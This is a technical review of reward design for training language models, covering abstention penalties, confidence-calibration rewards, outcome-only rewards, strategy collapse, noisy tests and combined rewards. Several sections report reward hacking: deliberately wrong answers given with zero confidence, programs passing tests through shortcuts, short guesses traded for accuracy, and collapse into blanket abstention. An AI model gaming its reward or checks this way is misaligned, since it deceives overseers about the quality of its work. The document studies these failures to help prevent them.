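They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0 the model almost never abstained, and it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1 it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its errors fell below 2%. With λ = 20 it abstained on everything.

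The run with λ = 10 nearly ended the same way. After about 80 training steps, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 it was answering 90% of them again. It still declined almost all the harder ones.

On competition mathematics with the larger Qwen3.5-4B, a small penalty (λ = 1) cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered right answers only from about 88.6% to 87.6%. With λ = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and right answers fell to about 63%, a loss of roughly three right answers for each wrong one avoided. That is a good trade if a wrong answer counts ten times as much as a right one, but a bad one if they count equally.

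Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on varying penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt, which is close to what open rubrics require. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. The separate models worked well in sequence, where the most cautious model answered first and any problem it declined went to the next. When the sequence stopped before the model trained without a penalty, it got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong, abstained on 4.6%, and averaged about 1.5 queries per problem.

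Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, a. A model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering, so abstaining earns more when p is below (1 + a)/2. The table shows their results on multiple-choice medical questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

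| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The first row is what the formula predicts. Each question has four possible answers, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time and earns −0.5 on average, and abstaining offers no advantage.

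The collapse in the last row could have happened even if training worked correctly. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right when it had to answer, which would earn it about −0.06 per question. If it could not tell which answers it knew, it would do better by always abstaining, which earns 0.3 per question. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, so always answering would earn it 0.35, more than it would get by always abstaining. Under the same penalty, Qwen did better still by answering selectively, averaging about 0.50.

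Training can also fail because the model rarely abstains to begin with. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training. Even with an abstention reward of −0.25, it finished at 0%, because it abstained too rarely for training to reinforce the behavior. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain before reinforcement learning, using examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, this version abstained on 39% of problems and got 26% wrong, but only 35% right.

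### How training can get stuck on abstaining

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a right-or-wrong reward with a fixed three-way reward of 1, 0 and −1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The figures are percentages of questions.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: abstained | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: wrong |
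|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt allowing abstention | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy and eliminated abstention in both models, but it increased wrong answers only in Qwen, which had abstained on a third of the questions before training. Llama had hardly abstained to begin with, so its wrong answers fell as its accuracy improved. This complicates the claim that right-or-wrong rewards cause hallucination, because how much harm they do depends on how often the model used to abstain.

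Under the fixed three-way reward, both models got fewer questions right than before training. Gao and colleagues trace this to how GRPO compares rollouts for the same question. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with six wrong answers at −1 and two abstentions at 0, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention gets an adjusted score of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6.

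Setting the abstention reward at −0.99 would change neither adjusted score, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Tuning the abstention reward therefore has no effect on these groups. These groups push the model towards abstaining in general, before it has learned which questions it can answer. If every rollout comes to abstain, all the adjusted scores are zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". In their runs with the smallest batch size, 64, the model fell into it completely.

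Their method, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group. If at least one rollout is right, the question counts as answerable, and abstentions score −1 like wrong answers. If none is right, abstentions score 1. In a first stage, half of the training data uses the plain right-or-wrong reward. Under that reward, a group of only wrong answers and abstentions gives no training signal, because every rollout in it scores 0. The second stage uses the new reward throughout.

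The method failed when the whole first stage used the right-or-wrong reward. The model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward, and the model finished with 0% abstention and 44.5% wrong answers.

KARL made Llama both more accurate and less often wrong than it was before training. Whether KARL is better than the fixed reward depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Based on the table, KARL is better for Llama if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right one, and for Qwen if it is less than about 0.75 times. For Llama, KARL also scores higher on the fixed reward's own scale (0.26 against 0.23), so training directly on that reward did not maximize it. For Qwen, the fixed reward did better on that scale (0.07 against 0.02), despite much lower accuracy.

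### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, which leaves the decision about what to trust to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score each response with

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

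p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

Differentiating with respect to q gives 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is q = p, and the average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the right-or-wrong reward.

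On six unfamiliar tasks, right-or-wrong grading widened this gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward narrowed it to 0.21. Accuracy on those tasks was 56.2% with the new reward and 53.9% with right-or-wrong grading. In mathematics, the gap was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with right-or-wrong grading.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to this formula can make it better for a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the Brier term counts double, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5. In those cases it does better to give an answer it knows is wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, which earns 0. Replacing the Brier term with one based on the logarithm of the confidence raises this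 threshold to about 0.65. With the Brier score alone, and no separate reward for being right, the model can get full marks by giving an answer it knows is wrong with zero confidence.

Tan and colleagues observed all of this in Qwen2.5-3B. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, a reward with a doubled Brier term led to 53.0% accuracy on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% under a right-or-wrong reward. The model had given up mainly on the questions it found difficult. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, and the Brier score alone did so on every dataset. Some of these models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The rewards that were safe in theory mostly kept accuracy close to that of right-or-wrong training, which produced the most overconfident models.

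The paper also connects this approach to the penalty t/(1 − t). Imagine that a model with stated confidence q faces every threshold t at once, answers wherever t is below q, and abstains elsewhere. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²,

and a wrong one earns

−∫₀^q 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −q².

These are exactly the rewards in Damani and colleagues' formula. It trains for all thresholds together, with more weight on the low ones.

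A designer who knows how harmful an error would be may do better to train with a penalty that reflects that harm. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method, Reinforced Hesitation, with a right-or-wrong reward on mathematics problems. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation did better when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was large.

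### Scoring abstention as correct

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) kept a two-valued reward but grouped abstention with right answers instead of errors. Its Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward gives a response 0 if a second language model finds any contradiction between the response and documents retrieved from the web, and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a right answer.

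After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about mostly obscure subjects, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. Of the questions it attempted, the model got 40.2% right on PopQA, up from 22.3% before training, and 60.9% right on GPQA, up from 49.4%.

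A model could get a perfect score under this reward by abstaining on everything. The KL penalty prevents that because it preserves the reference model's ratio of right answers to abstentions, which both get the top reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model answers a familiar question correctly 90% of the time, abstains 1% of the time and is wrong 9% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves 99% right answers and 1% abstentions. On an obscure question, it might be right 2% of the time, abstain 8% and be wrong 90%. Removing the wrong answers there leaves 20% right answers and 80% abstentions. The model abstains where it should, although nobody has set a threshold. This works only if the reference model's ratio of abstentions to right answers is already higher on questions it doesn't know.

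Chen and colleagues argue that a two-valued reward is also harder to game than a continuous one. They compared it with VeriScore, which measures the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise that share by adding true but irrelevant statements, or by replacing details with generalities that are hard to get wrong. Training on VeriScore lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the general quality of answers, from 54.7 to 42.2. Training on the two-valued reward lowered it only to 53.9. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

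Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to combining a two-valued score with a check of the response as a whole. When they converted VeriScore to pass or fail with a threshold of 0.5, answer quality still suffered, so having only two values does not explain the whole advantage. Their comparison cannot fully separate the two factors, though, because a response could pass the VeriScore version with up to half of its claims unsupported.

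The new merging also has a drawback, because the model got fewer questions right when it was free to abstain. Based on the published percentages, right answers fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. The model had not lost the knowledge, because when it had to guess, it was as accurate as before.

With a KL penalty of 0.001, the model in one experiment learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which seldom contradict anything. A penalty of 0.003 prevented this. The reward scores a bare outline the same as a detailed and accurate account. A long article with one wrong date scores zero, as does one that is invented throughout. A false claim gets full marks if none of the retrieved documents contradicts it.

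## Final-answer and test rewards: sound and unsound work scored alike

The rewards in the previous section depended on whether an answer was right, wrong or withheld, not on how the model reached it. Developers train language models the same way on mathematics and programming, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer or a program. A checker compares the answer with a key or runs the program against tests, and the reward depends only on the result of this check.

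A reward that checks only the final answer or the test results gives the same score to valid derivations and lucky guesses, and to programs that solve the task and programs that only fit the tests. It also scores all working methods alike, so a model that can use five methods gets no more reward than one that always uses the same method.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

On hard problems, about half of a model's correct answers can rest on faulty reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) examines solutions to 146 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. The models got 117 answers right, but human graders found sound reasoning behind 58 of them. In one of the three groups of problems, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning.

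*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower share of flawed solutions, between 20% and 40% of correct attempts, for three open models on another set of mathematics problems. Typical flaws were guessing the answer and skipping necessary steps. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, graded the solutions, and the researchers examined some cases by hand.

Model graders can be too strict or too lenient. Ding and colleagues found that many of them flagged trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes the opposite error, where a correct final answer leads the grader to miss bad reasoning. It reports that a simple classifier, trained to tell valid from invalid reasoning using a model's internal activations, was about 89% accurate on solutions the model had graded correctly. Its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions with right answers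 that the model had accepted as valid. Some drop was likely because the model had already misjudged these cases, but a classifier trained on examples of every kind also struggled with them.

### Whether training makes the reasoning sounder

If outputs in the same cell keep their relative probabilities, as they do at the KL-penalty optimum, training should not change the share of correct answers to a given question that come from flawed work. Ding and colleagues observed something close to this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a final-answer reward. The model's accuracy rose steadily, while the share of its correct answers that came from flawed work stayed at around 30%.

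Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that the same reward improves reasoning indirectly, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Let q be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, and b the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group of rollouts, the average adjusted score under GRPO is

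(1 − q)(a − b)/σ for sound reasoning and −q(a − b)/σ for flawed reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose q is 0.3, a is 0.9 and b is 0.4. Sound attempts then score about 0.70 on average and flawed ones about −0.30, although the checker never looks at the reasoning. If training raises q to 0.6 while a and b stay the same, the sound share of correct answers rises from 49% to 77%.

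The two predictions differ because they apply to different things. The ratio property applies to each complete text separately, so a flawed solution that reaches the right answer by luck does as well as a sound one. Wen and colleagues treat sound reasoning as a habit that training strengthens or weakens as a whole, and careless habits become weaker because they often produce wrong answers. Their theorem requires a to be greater than b. A shortcut that reliably gives the right answer breaks this condition, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can then reinforce the shortcut.

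Researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and had an 8-billion-parameter model check each solution several times. The share of correct answers reached by sound reasoning rose slowly from the first steps of training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws.

Requiring sound reasoning as well as a correct answer also changes how trained and untrained models compare. If only the answer counts, the untrained model solves as many competition problems as the trained one, given enough attempts at each. When Wen and colleagues required both, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and it did no better than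 the untrained model on a third, which contains many physics problems.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning in correct solutions. The reasoning was worse on questions that the model being trained seldom got right at the start, and it stayed poor throughout training on questions the model failed to learn. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees little when the model rarely samples a sound solution to reinforce.

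### Reasoning the answer does not depend on

Even valid reasoning may have little to do with how the model chose its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at each successive token (a word or part of a word). It compares the probability of the model's answer at each cut with its probability after the full reasoning, then averages the differences. The average is zero if the answer was equally likely throughout, even before the reasoning began.

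A second measure tests whether an outside reader could follow the reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. With training, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 of them, and the reasoning's sufficiency decreased in 17. Both measures rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

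On puzzles where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. Reasoning was largely unnecessary on those puzzles, so these results may not apply to problems that a model can solve only by reasoning.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports the opposite pattern across finished models. OpenAI's o4-mini had reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and on five of six tasks, between 74% and 88% of its reasoning steps were necessary for its answer. The figure was below 18% for general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4. On medical questions, though, only 24% of o4-mini's steps were necessary. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

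Yu and colleagues found that, in their own setting, it helped to train the model on a small set of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning. It also helped to add their two measures to the reward, which raised both measures and kept accuracy at the level of ordinary training.

### Scoring the steps as well

FAPO, a method from Ding and colleagues, gives a right answer 1 if the reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and gives a wrong answer −1. Under GRPO, the effect of the 0 depends on the other scores in the group. These examples show the adjusted scores in two groups of eight rollouts.

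| Group | Sound and right | Flawed but right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | 2.1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | 0.9 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

Training encourages flawed solutions as long as wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and discourages them after that. Ding and colleagues wanted this switch because flawed solutions help a weak model get started. In a trial that scored flawed solutions the same as wrong answers from the beginning, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better than under ordinary training.

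The method needs a detector for flawed reasoning, and training one raises the same problem, because a detector that only answers "flawed" or "sound" can earn its reward by guessing. Ding and colleagues therefore also had the detector name the first faulty step, and deducted more from its reward the further its answer was from the true step. The resulting 4-billion-parameter detector outperformed Qwen3-32B, the larger model that had labelled its training examples.

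Models trained with FAPO produced fewer flawed solutions and did better on competition mathematics and science questions. FAPO did not lengthen their answers, and it added less than 20% to training time. The evidence on flaws comes mostly from Qwen3-32B, whose judgements had also shaped the detector, but a manual check supported the finding.

A more detailed score can make things worse. Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the proportion of steps before the first error. A ten-step solution that goes wrong at step nine would get 0.8, while three safe steps followed by a jump to the answer would get 1. The model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about, and its early gains stalled.

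*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that rewarding intermediate steps helped small models solve more problems, but models trained on step rewards alone wrote long-winded solutions. On a 45-question test, their solutions differed in length from the reference solutions by an average of 6.49 steps, the most of any condition.

### Why variety disappears

A designer can at least try to grade the soundness of a single solution, but variety is a property of the whole policy, so no score for one answer can measure it. The KL-penalty optimum should preserve variety, because equally rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities. In practice, models trained with RLVR often get more problems right on the first attempt but lose some of the alternatives they could produce before. Given many attempts, they sometimes solve fewer problems than the original model. Three papers from 2026 explain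 this by dropping different assumptions behind the ratio property.

Dymetman drops the assumption that the model can represent the ideal distribution. Removing every failing output while keeping the passing ones in the same proportions as in the reference model may require coordination across a whole text. Memorising one passing text is much easier. When the KL penalty is weak, a small gain in pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety, so training favours memorisation.

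His illustration uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 sequences pass. The trained model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot compare the last symbol with the first. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal distribution gives about 49% to the six passing sequences whose middle symbol differs from the other two, which the trained model rarely produced.

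The search must have missed a better policy in the last step, from three sequences to one, because the model's limits do not explain that step. A policy that spreads its probability over 000, 111 and 222 also passes every time and stays closer to the reference model, so it scores better on the training objective. Dymetman found a similar failure in a model that could represent the ideal distribution but still collapsed under a weak penalty, because the steep early gains in pass rate pulled it towards a single answer. Starting from a policy trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the problem.

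He suggests replacing the usual KL objective with one that measures how well the policy covers the ideal distribution. This objective strongly penalizes the policy for leaving out a passing answer. But when the model is too limited, the policy with the best coverage can still have a low pass rate. In the three-symbol example, that policy passed 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model's 35%.

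### Common answers get larger updates

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead follows the policy during training and drops the assumption that it reaches the KL-penalty optimum. In the simple model of policy gradients described earlier, an output's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. If outputs i and j have the same reward, and A is their shared advantage, then

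d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = A · (p_i − p_j).

The more common output therefore pulls ahead whenever A is positive, and its lead makes the next update larger still.

The bug-fixing model from the first section starts with 10% careful fixes, 30% shortcuts and 60% failures. The average reward is 0.4, so passing attempts have an advantage of 0.6. The shortcut's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.18 and the careful fix's at 0.06. Without a KL penalty, by the time failures have fallen to 10%, roughly 80% of attempts are shortcuts and 10% are careful fixes, so nearly all the improvement in the pass rate has come from shortcuts.

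The paper calls this collapse inevitable and says the gap grows exponentially, but exponential growth requires a lasting advantage. With a pass-or-fail reward, the advantage A shrinks as failures disappear, so the drift slows. A KL penalty also opposes the drift. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same winner-take-all competition for GRPO. In their model, the correct approach that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others.

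In one experiment, an agent on a grid could reach two equally rewarded goals, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. When trained with GRPO, the agent reached both early on but ended up going to the first almost every time, even with a bonus for randomness. The paper's remedy divides each reward by the share of attempts in the group that reached the same outcome. If a group of eight attempts contains one careful fix and two shortcuts, each with an original reward of 1, the careful fix gets 8 and each shortcut gets 4.

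The paper also trained language models on three kinds of problem with many valid answers, and measured how many of those answers each model could produce.

| Problem | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit some observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains depend on the settings. The 43.9% for causal graphs was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and rescaling limit, and with groups of four the figure was only 17.6%.

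Rescaling also requires a way to tell which outputs count as the same outcome. In the bug example, the designer would have to distinguish a careful fix from a shortcut, which the tests cannot do. A designer who could do that might prefer to reward the careful fix directly. Rescaling also promotes whatever is rare among the passing outputs, including bad ones.

### Strategies that learn together

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) drop the assumption that a model can adjust each answer separately. All answers share network parameters, so reinforcing one changes the probability of others. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. When they checked this on mathematics problems, answers that used the same method affected one another much more than answers that used different methods did.

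Strategies can differ in average reward even when all their successful answers score 1. Suppose one method works 90% of the time and another 80%, and the model can choose the method but not whether it works. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of choosing the first method over the second by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that when the reward gap is large enough relative to the penalty, almost all the probability falls on the best strategy.

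Their main argument concerns a sudden loss of accuracy late in training, which they observed with GRPO and four other recipes. It has two parts:

- As long as accuracy is neither 0% nor 100%, training is very likely to concentrate each question's probability on a single strategy.
- Keeping up a given accuracy across many questions requires a minimum number of usable strategies, provided that the questions have sufficiently different answers.

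Eventually the first tendency violates the second requirement, and accuracy collapses. The proviso matters on GPQA, the set of science questions, where the researchers do not expect a loss of strategies to cause the same collapse because there are only four answer choices per question.

They also derived a warning signal from how closely the updates for different answers align. It usually rose above its alarm threshold well before accuracy fell.

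In their remedy, Mesh Learning, another language model suggests four methods for each training question. The model being trained tries all four, and an extra term in the objective slows down methods that are gaining faster than the rest. With this training, Qwen3-4B got 56.7% of attempts right on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best ordinary recipes. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to four problems. On a 500-problem mathematics test, the improvement was 2.5 points. Suggesting methods without the extra term brought little or no benefit, which supports the idea that competition between strategies was the problem.

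### Tests that accept wrong programs

In the examples so far, the answer key was correct even when the reasoning was not. Programming tests are less reliable because they try only some of the inputs a program might receive. Rad and colleagues expect test coverage to get worse as tasks get harder, until passing the tests is only weak evidence that a program works.

They summarise a checker's quality by

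J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

In their model of GRPO, the probability w of a wrong answer changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²,

where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is negative, so that the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, training makes them more common.

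Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and altered the test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
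| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model predicts that, as long as J is positive, noise only slows learning. The runs lasted two passes through the data, too short to show whether those with noisy tests would have caught up.

At the same J of 0.3, accepting incorrect programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite, that progress is faster when the checker never rejects a correct program. The early stages explain the result better. At the starting success rate, J/σ is about 1.6 when the checker only errs by rejecting correct programs and 0.7 when it only errs by accepting incorrect ones, so learning begins more than twice as fast in the first case.

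Real tests also make systematic errors, which a policy can learn to exploit during training. J then changes as the policy changes, a possibility that Rad and colleagues mention but do not test.

The bug-fixing example shows that an early measurement of J can be misleading. At the start, 90% of attempts are wrong and the tests accept a third of those, so J is high, at 0.67. Under the simple updates without a KL penalty, the share of careful fixes rises from 10% to about 12% and then falls back to 10%. By then the tests accept 89% of wrong attempts, J has dropped to 0.11, and the pass rate has climbed from 40% to 90%.

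Better tests help most if the model cannot predict which shortcuts they will catch. Suppose extra tests reject half of all shortcuts at random, which lowers a shortcut's average reward to 0.5. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the optimal policy then produces about 1.1 shortcuts for every careful fix instead of 3. If the extra tests always reject the same kind of shortcut, training can shift the model toward the kind they miss.

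## Several rewards added into one number

A program can pass every test and still be too long, unsafe to run, or in a format other software cannot read. Developers therefore often add scores for length, safety and format to the score for correctness. A format score can also help early in training, when a weak model rarely solves hard problems but can learn to put its answer where the checker looks. Open questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no answer key, so developers write a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should do. Another language model scores the answer on each item, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of those scores.

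When several rewards are added together, answers with different qualities can get the same total. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a short answer 0.5 and a well-formatted answer 0.5. A right answer that is long and badly formatted then ties with a wrong answer that is short and well formatted. A policy can also make up for losing one reward by earning more of another, at a rate fixed by their sizes. If reasoning at length raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 50%, it gains 0.4 on average but loses the 0.5 for brevity, so the policy earns more by giving a short guess.

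*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports this outcome for language models trained on a reward for correctness and a second reward, such as one for brevity. Across several models, tasks and ways of combining the rewards, the share of answers earning the second reward rose towards 100% while correctness collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to giving neither reward priority, since it happened even when both rewards measured what they were meant to.

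### How GRPO treats a total

When developers use GRPO with several rewards, they usually add them up and then normalise the total by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Researchers call the result the advantage.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information this can hide. With two marks that are each 0 or 1, a rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2, so two rollouts can have six pairs of totals, ignoring order. GRPO reduces these to two patterns of advantages: both are zero if the totals are equal, and otherwise the better rollout gets 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the gap. If one rollout earns nothing, GRPO therefore reinforces the other no more for earning both marks than for earning one.

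Their method, GDPO, normalises each mark separately within the group and then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 1 now give advantages of −1 and 1, totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and 2, and equal totals still give zero, so three distinct patterns remain. A final rescaling across the training batch does not change their order.

In a group of four, separate normalisation also changes which answers tie:

| Correct | Well formatted | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
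|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The right answer comes out ahead under GDPO because correctness is rarer in this group. If a share q of the group earns a mark, earning it adds

1 / √(q(1 − q))

to a rollout's advantage. That is 2.31 for correctness, which one rollout in four earns, and 2 for format, which half of them earn. If two answers were right and only one well formatted, a wrong answer in the right format would outrank the right answers. And if the four rollouts earn both marks, correctness only, format only and neither, each mark is equally common, and the middle two tie under both methods. GDPO thus sets the trade-off by how common each mark is, not by what the designer cares about.

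The formula also gives a large weight to a reward that nearly every answer earns. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right and only one, a right answer, is badly formatted. GDPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.87, far below the −0.74 it gives a wrong answer in the right format. GRPO would give both the same advantage.

Liu and colleagues also give an incorrect example, in which two of three rollouts earn only the first mark and the third earns only the second. They say GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but all three advantages are zero, as under GRPO, because each rollout's second mark is one minus its first and the normalised values cancel when added. So if every right answer in a group is badly formatted and every wrong one is well formatted, neither method favours the right answers unless the designer gives the two marks different weights.

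Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove that GRPO merges combinations of marks for any number of rewards, including continuous ones. Hold the other rollouts in the group fixed, and let the remaining rollout have marks r_k with weights w_k. Its total is

s = Σ w_k r_k.

The group's mean and standard deviation then depend on this rollout only through its weighted total s, and so does the rollout's advantage. Any two sets of marks with the same total therefore get the same advantage. If each reward is normalised separately, the advantage is Σ w_k f_k(r_k), where each function f_k depends on the other rollouts' scores for that reward, so two sets of marks with the same total will generally get different advantages.

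But GDPO still reduces several numbers to one, so some combinations of continuous marks must still tie, though they are different combinations. *RVPO* (2026) points out that averaging the normalised rewards also lets a high mark on one reward compensate for a low mark on another.

### What GDPO changed in practice

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for format and another for the correctness of the call. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it followed the format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 points and format by 0.6. A simpler repair, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, did much worse, and the smaller model trained that way never learned the format.

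On mathematics problems, a response earned one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on the 2024 AIME competition. In the last two rows, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was also right.

| Training | Right answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
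| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if right | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if right | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the plain sum, GRPO and GDPO both made the model's answers much shorter and less accurate. The same happened on AIME with the other two models. During training of the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO did. On easier mathematics tests, the two methods were often close, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate.

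GDPO also helped in programming, where one reward was the share of tests passed and another, for length, counted only if every test passed. On the CodeContests problems, the pass rate was 65.8% with GDPO and 63.2% with GRPO. After the researchers added a third reward for running without errors, the pass rates were equal, but fewer of GDPO's programs failed to run (2.5% against 3.9%) and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit.

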